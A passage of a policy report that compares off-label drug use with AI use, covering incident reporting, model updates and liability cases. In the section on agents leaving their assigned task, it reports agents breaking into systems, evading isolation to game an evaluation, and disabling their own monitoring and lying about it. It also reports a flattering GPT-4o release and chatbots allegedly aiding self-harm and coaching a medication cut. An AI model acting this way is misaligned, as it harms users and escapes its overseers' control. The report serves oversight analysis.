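The published categories are too broad to measure off-label use. One of the 24 topics combines health with fitness, beauty and self-care, so a request for a skincare routine falls under the same topic as a question about insulin dosage. OpenAI could use a classifier to count how often people ask ChatGPT Health for a diagnosis, but it has not published such a figure.

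### Privacy limits on the studies

No researcher reads the conversations in OpenAI's studies. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, software removes personal details, detaches each message from its account and then classifies it. OpenAI (2026) also withholds figures for small groups and adds a little random error to the rest so that nobody can use them to identify individuals. When Chatterji and colleagues linked messages to users' occupations, they released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

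These precautions are reasonable, because people confide in chatbots about illness, crime and their marriages. But a dangerous use may well be rare, and a table that requires 100 users would omit a use with 60. OpenAI's sample also excludes users who declare an age under 18, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and accounts that the company has closed or banned. The data therefore cannot be used to study children or many of the people who broke the usage policy most seriously.

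The limits apply to published research. A developer's own safety staff can trace a flagged conversation to an account, which they must do to close the account. Outsiders have to rely on the developer to report what its staff find.

### What happens after the conversation

If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably indigestion and he never writes again, the developer can't tell from its data whether he recovered, went to hospital or died. A drug regulator knows less about why a patient took a tablet, but a heart attack would appear in the patient's hospital records, and researchers could link it to his prescriptions.

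Developers have tried to judge from the text alone whether a conversation went well. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to rate its own success from anonymised transcripts. This may work for a computer program, because the user can run it and report any problems in the same conversation, but a confident wrong diagnosis can look like a success until the patient gets worse.

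Anthropic's June report points to a better method. The company surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to a sample of up to 20 sessions each, without exposing individual conversations. The survey was about jobs, but a developer could use the same technique to ask people who had sought medical advice whether they later saw a doctor and what the doctor found. The results would need careful reading, because only 12 per cent of Anthropic's linked respondents were women, the company left out infrequent users, and a survey cannot reach people who have died.

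Use inside other companies' products is harder to track. OpenAI's published data leave out its business and education accounts, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that this understates use at work and in education. Anthropic includes requests that businesses send to it directly, but not those sent through other companies' cloud services. Even a developer that has the text of a request may not know what the deployer did with the answer. If a recruitment tool uses a model to score CVs, the model's developer may see the CVs and the scores but not which applicants the employer interviewed.

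The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use the copies they download. It can count downloads, but one download may serve a student for an afternoon or a hospital group for years.

| Question | US drugs | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use seen? | Partly: records show the prescription but seldom the reason | Mostly: the developer receives the text | Only by whoever runs the model |
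| Is the outcome seen? | Partly: in reports and later medical records | Seldom: only if the user comes back and describes it | Not by the developer |
| Is there a denominator? | Not in voluntary reports, but insurance claims can supply one | Yes: the developer can count users and conversations | No: downloads are not users |
| Who must report harm? | Manufacturers | Developers of the most capable models, for grave incidents | The same developers, if they learn of the incident |

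### Who has to report an AI incident

Makers of AI medical devices have long had to report deaths and serious injuries to FDA. For other AI products, the broadest duty is in the EU's AI Act. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to:

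- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure. The definition of an incident is not limited to the system's intended purpose, so an incident caused by off-label use can count. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights fall under this duty, because device law already covers injuries.

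The threshold of a single death or serious injury is close to the one for drugs, but DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised the definition as vague. The word "indirectly" could make a provider responsible for tracing long chains of events. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in 2025. Few companies need them yet, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will send its reports to the EU's central AI Office.

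Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

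Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then provide an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give users a clear way to report them. These sources partly make up for a developer's inability to see what happens after a conversation.

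California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

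- Someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

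The man with bromide poisoning had consulted ChatGPT. If a drug had put him in hospital through a reaction missing from its label, the manufacturer would have had 15 days to report it. SB 53 would not require a report, because one poisoning is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk and the case involved no stolen model weights or loss of control. The same injury in Europe might qualify as serious harm to health under the EU code. A developer that signed the code should also find such a case once doctors publish it.

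### When the model changes but its name does not

Isotretinoin capsules sold today contain the same active ingredient as those sold in 1982, and a manufacturer needs FDA's approval before making a major change to how it produces a drug. Evidence about a drug can therefore build up over decades. Eguale's results appeared about five years after the follow-up ended, but doctors were still prescribing many of the same drugs.

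OpenAI regularly replaces or adjusts the models behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o without changing the model's name, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, little better than guessing. Identifying primes is not a common use of a chatbot, but a hospital that had tested the March version on its own task could not have assumed that its results still held in June.

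Business customers can often choose a date-stamped version that stays fixed until the developer retires it, but members of the public usually cannot. Independent research also lags behind new releases. The trial by Bean and colleagues, for example, tested outdated models.

The uses change as well. Deming reports that writing fell from 34 to 24 per cent of ChatGPT messages in a year, and technical help from nearly 12 to 5 per cent. On Claude.ai, the share of traffic from the ten most common tasks fell from 24 per cent in November 2025 to 19 per cent three months later. An earlier year's safety record may therefore describe a different model and a different mix of questions from the current ones.

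Developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare the results with the old one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in some error from 1 to 2 per 1,000 conversations, a developer needs about 23,500 conversations with each version. A service that handles a million conversations a day could collect both sets in just over an hour. But this works only for errors that software can recognise in the text.

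The FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring would fail if companies monitored user satisfaction instead of harm. OpenAI compared the flattering version of GPT-4o with its predecessor before the full release, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

Frequent updates can also destroy evidence, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a fault if the developer quickly patches the model after an injury. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers who are investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

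### When an agent leaves its assigned task

Off-label use of a drug begins when someone decides to use it differently, whereas an AI agent can go outside its assigned task even if its user follows every rule.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In July, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

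A study that classifies conversations by what the user asked for would miss such an event, because it would record only the cybersecurity test that OpenAI had assigned. To find the break-in, someone has to examine what the agents did, including the commands they ran and the computers they contacted. Users are also less likely to notice a problem as they delegate more. In Anthropic's June data, the typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while the typical session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, contained one human prompt.

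The 19 cases have the same weaknesses as voluntary drug reports. They cannot be turned into a rate without the number of tasks OpenAI's agents carried out, and a company that discloses more incidents may be looking harder for them. Disclosure can also be slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

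Agents can also interfere with monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. SB 53 would require a report only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, using records the agent may have been able to change. Keeping those records on a system the agent cannot reach would at least let an outside investigator check the developer's judgement.

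## Liability when a product is used outside its label

In US drug injury cases, liability depends heavily on the label, because it records what the manufacturer told doctors about the risk. OpenAI has argued in court that its terms of use are also relevant to deciding blame, although the company wrote them alone and addressed them to the user.

### The manufacturer's duty to warn

State law governs most US claims over drug injuries. A manufacturer must warn of risks it knows or should know about. Many courts extend this duty to off-label uses the company can foresee, so a company that knows doctors prescribe its antidepressant for insomnia may have to warn them about the risks of that use. An injured patient who sues over a warning must show that it was inadequate and that a better one would have prevented the injury.

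Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the company normally has to warn only the doctor. A patient can't get a prescription drug without a doctor, who knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks, so courts treat an adequate warning to the doctor as enough even if the patient never sees it. Under the same doctrine, a claim usually fails if the doctor testifies that a stronger warning would have made no difference. The cisapride studies suggest that many doctors could truthfully say this.

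Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Courts make exceptions where the doctor plays a smaller part, as in mass vaccination. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let a manufacturer rely on the doctrine for a contraceptive implant it had advertised directly to women. For medicines sold without a prescription, the manufacturer has to warn the buyer.

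### The doctor's exposure

Prescribing a drug off-label is not in itself malpractice. According to *Off-Label Use*, guidance from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, a doctor is judged by what similarly trained practitioners would do, whatever the manufacturer recommends. The legal risk grows if the doctor prescribes against a boxed warning or for a purpose that the package insert rules out. An injury may then lead to a lawsuit or an investigation by the state licensing board.

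The insurer advises doctors to look for guidelines that support the use, record any contraindications, get the patient's written consent, and check beforehand that their insurance covers the use. This is more than the law requires, because insurers gain from caution. A doctor who does all of it has a good defence even if the patient is harmed, so some patients injured by a reasonable off-label prescription receive no compensation.

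### Wyeth v. Levine

In 2000 Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and nausea. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by IV push, which is faster and riskier than a drip. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to avoid IV push. Wyeth argued that a state jury could not find the label inadequate after the FDA had approved it.

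The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) by six votes to three. It held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, and noted that FDA's rules let a company strengthen a warning before the agency approves the new text. Wyeth could have avoided liability only with clear evidence that FDA would have refused the change. Levine's lawyers had shown that at least 20 earlier injections of the drug had ended in amputation.

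The physician assistant had given more than the recommended dose and had continued after Levine complained of pain. The jury still found Wyeth liable, so a manufacturer can be liable even when a clinician departs from the label.

Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs. Their manufacturers must copy the brand's label and cannot strengthen its warnings on their own, so patients generally can't sue them for failing to do so. Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, so this is a large gap. In both decisions, liability depended on whether the company had the power to change the warning.

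That principle would work against an AI developer, because it can rewrite its warnings at any time without asking a regulator. It can also change a hosted model, whereas a drug company cannot alter its molecule without seeking a new approval. Plaintiffs can therefore argue both that the developer should have warned people and that it should have built the product differently.

### Who receives a chatbot's warning

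The developer of a consumer chatbot deals directly with the user, without a learned intermediary, as does the manufacturer of a painkiller sold in a supermarket. The FDA often expects a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter to test whether ordinary buyers understand the label, whereas a chatbot's user may only have to click to accept the terms.

Business products are different because developers often require a qualified person to review the model's advice. A developer could argue that this reviewer takes the place of the doctor, which is reasonable if the reviewer knows where the model fails. In Ghassemi's billing example, a hospital reviewer who hasn't been told that the model misses certain conditions is hardly a learned intermediary.

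A developer's written ban on a use is good evidence that it foresaw the use, which weakens the defence that the user misused the product. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extreme misuse can still reduce what the company pays. If a jury puts the damages at $10 million and assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the user, the company owes $8 million.

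### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, makes seven claims. Four concern the product. They allege design defect and failure to warn, each as both negligence and strict liability, which does not require the family to prove carelessness. The other three are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets Adam's estate pursue claims he would have had.

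The main allegation is that OpenAI loosened its own rules. From July 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm. In May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give users who discussed suicide a space to feel heard, and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The complaint alleges that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

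A flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody, so a model that continues the conversation is not necessarily less safe. The complaint's stronger allegations are that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign that his family might notice, gave him information about methods, and offered to draft a suicide note.

It also alleges that OpenAI could see the danger. By March 2025 Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and two-thirds of his conversations touched on mental health. OpenAI's software could block requests for copyrighted text, but it never ended a conversation with him. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm risk of 0 per cent, although the image made his intention plain. That score suggests a serious fault in the tool, but also makes it harder to argue that the company's systems detected the emergency and failed to act.

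On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had scored 100 per cent on a self-harm test that used single questions, but 73.5 per cent on one that used whole conversations. *Wyeth v. Levine* suggests that a court would want to know when the company learned of the weakness and what it did in the meantime.

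### OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that anything had caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in a passage quoted by Futurism. Gizmodo lists three rules that OpenAI said he had broken: he needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, could not use it for suicide or self-harm, and could not bypass its safety measures.

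OpenAI also disputed causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), says that the family quoted his chats selectively, but does not mention the terms of use.

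The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

Of the three rules, the one against bypassing safeguards is OpenAI's best argument, because someone who works hard to defeat a protection bears some responsibility for the result. The argument is weaker if the safeguards were easy to bypass. The rule on parental permission means little unless OpenAI tried to check for it. The ban on self-harm is the weakest, since it makes the injury itself a breach of contract. Antidepressants carry a boxed warning that doctors should watch young patients for suicidal thoughts, and a manufacturer would fail if it argued that a patient who had such thoughts had misused the drug.

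OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that the use was unforeseeable, because its terms prohibited that use by name. Defendants commonly list every possible defence at this stage, though, so OpenAI may not pursue this one. Contract law is also of limited help to OpenAI, because California lets minors cancel most contracts, and its courts generally don't let a company use standard terms to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer.

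### Where the case stands

The court put the case on hold before any jury had heard these arguments. In *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The judge stayed all 12 cases, including any challenge to the wording of the claims, until a single trial judge was assigned.

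*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the group. The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. A user's breach of the terms is a weaker defence against the states' suits, because they concern what the company told the public.

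Two rulings in related cases rested on grounds other than usage policies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed because they concerned specific design features. In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths because the state cases would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

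OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court agrees, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects product liability claims to fail, because product liability law covers products and not services. The family's negligence claims might survive, since service providers can also be negligent. The same commentary lists other unsettled questions, including whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. It also doubts that the usual design-defect test fits a language model, because developers often cannot trace an answer to a particular design choice.

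A developer's ability to monitor its users may also create duties to other people. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn. If courts held developers liable for every threat in their records, developers might monitor everyone far more closely or keep fewer records.

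### Whether doctors or developers should answer for medical AI

In clinics, the doctor is the learned intermediary between manufacturer and patient, and doctors do not want that role to make them liable for software they cannot inspect. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers took this position in comments on FDA's August 2026 discussion paper. They argued that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them and so should be responsible for their safety and performance.

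The opposing view is that clinicians should bear responsibility because they decide whether to follow the advice. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards said that physicians who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. A developer does not examine the patient and cannot stop a hospital from using a tool on patients it was never tested on. If physicians bore no responsibility, they would also have less reason to check the output.

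It would be sensible to hold the doctor responsible for mistakes that a competent doctor would catch, and the developer for error rates it measured or should have measured. A doctor can notice that an AI system has recommended penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy, but not that the system misses one stroke in ten, because that rate only becomes apparent across many patients. Drug law makes a similar division between the doctor's choice of drug and the manufacturer's knowledge of its side effects.

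FDA cannot grant what the provider groups want on its own, because state courts decide most injury claims, and its choices could even work against those groups. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA's most demanding form of device approval shields a manufacturer from most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route, so their manufacturers generally lack this protection. A stricter review of generative AI might therefore leave injured patients with fewer claims against developers.

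### One injury under both systems

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and died of a seizure in 2026. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes the lawsuit her family filed against OpenAI on 27 October. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT. When she asked about taking fewer pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT reportedly agreed enthusiastically and called this a common practice, using a term that several medical professionals said they had never heard. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT then designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug, in effect practising medicine without a licence.

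If a doctor had instead prescribed the same reduction, to a dose below the range on the label, the prescription would have been off-label. The two cases would compare as follows.

| | A doctor prescribes the reduction | ChatGPT proposes the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Who departed from the rules | The doctor, lawfully | Arguably OpenAI's own product, since OpenAI reserves tailored medical advice for services that involve a professional |
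| Main legal test | Would similarly trained doctors have done this? | Unsettled: was ChatGPT a defective product, or OpenAI negligent? |
| The manufacturer or developer's defence | The label warned the doctor about seizures when patients cut the dose | The terms and disclaimers warned the user |
| Who probably pays if the advice was careless | The doctor's malpractice insurer | OpenAI, or nobody |
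| Who can stop it happening again | The state medical board | OpenAI, or a court or state that compels it |

The drug manufacturer would probably owe nothing, because its warning reached someone trained to use it. If the manufacturer had known of deaths at the lower dose and left them off the label, it would share the blame, as Wyeth did. If OpenAI's defence succeeds in the ChatGPT case, the patient's family bears the whole loss.

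OpenAI could credibly dispute causation. Wan's drug had been working less well since about 2021, and she was already having seizures almost every day, so the parents must show that the reduction made the fatal seizure more likely. But a defence that she broke OpenAI's rules looks weaker than in *Raine*, because the clause on licensed advice does not cover someone who asks about her own pills.

Such a question would also be hard to call unforeseeable, given OpenAI's own figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over an overdose that followed the chatbot's advice on mixing drugs.

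### Whether a long list of bans protects the user

A developer can add a ban to its terms for almost nothing, and the ban may reduce its share of the fault. This could make a product less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter would cost $18 million a year and prevent five injuries a year, each of which would cost the developer $4 million in damages. The filter would save $20 million, so it is worth building. If a ban shifts a quarter of the fault to users, each injury costs the developer $3 million. The filter would then save only $15 million, and a company that considered only money would not build it.

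OpenAI's answer in *Raine* is direct evidence that a developer will use its rules in this way, but not that a court will accept the argument. Drug labels are indirect evidence, because manufacturers add long lists of side effects for fear of lawsuits, and these lists help the manufacturers more than a doctor in a hurry.

However, developers enforce some of their bans, which they would have little reason to do if the bans existed only for use in court. A ban can also hurt a developer in court by proving that it foresaw the harm. The developer therefore has a reason either to enforce the ban or to leave it out, and leaving it out would not make anyone safer.

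Courts could reduce the problem by counting a broken rule against the user only if the developer had made a reasonable effort to enforce it. A user would then bear part of the blame for getting around a working age check or several refusals, but not for asking a forbidden question that ChatGPT answered at the first attempt.
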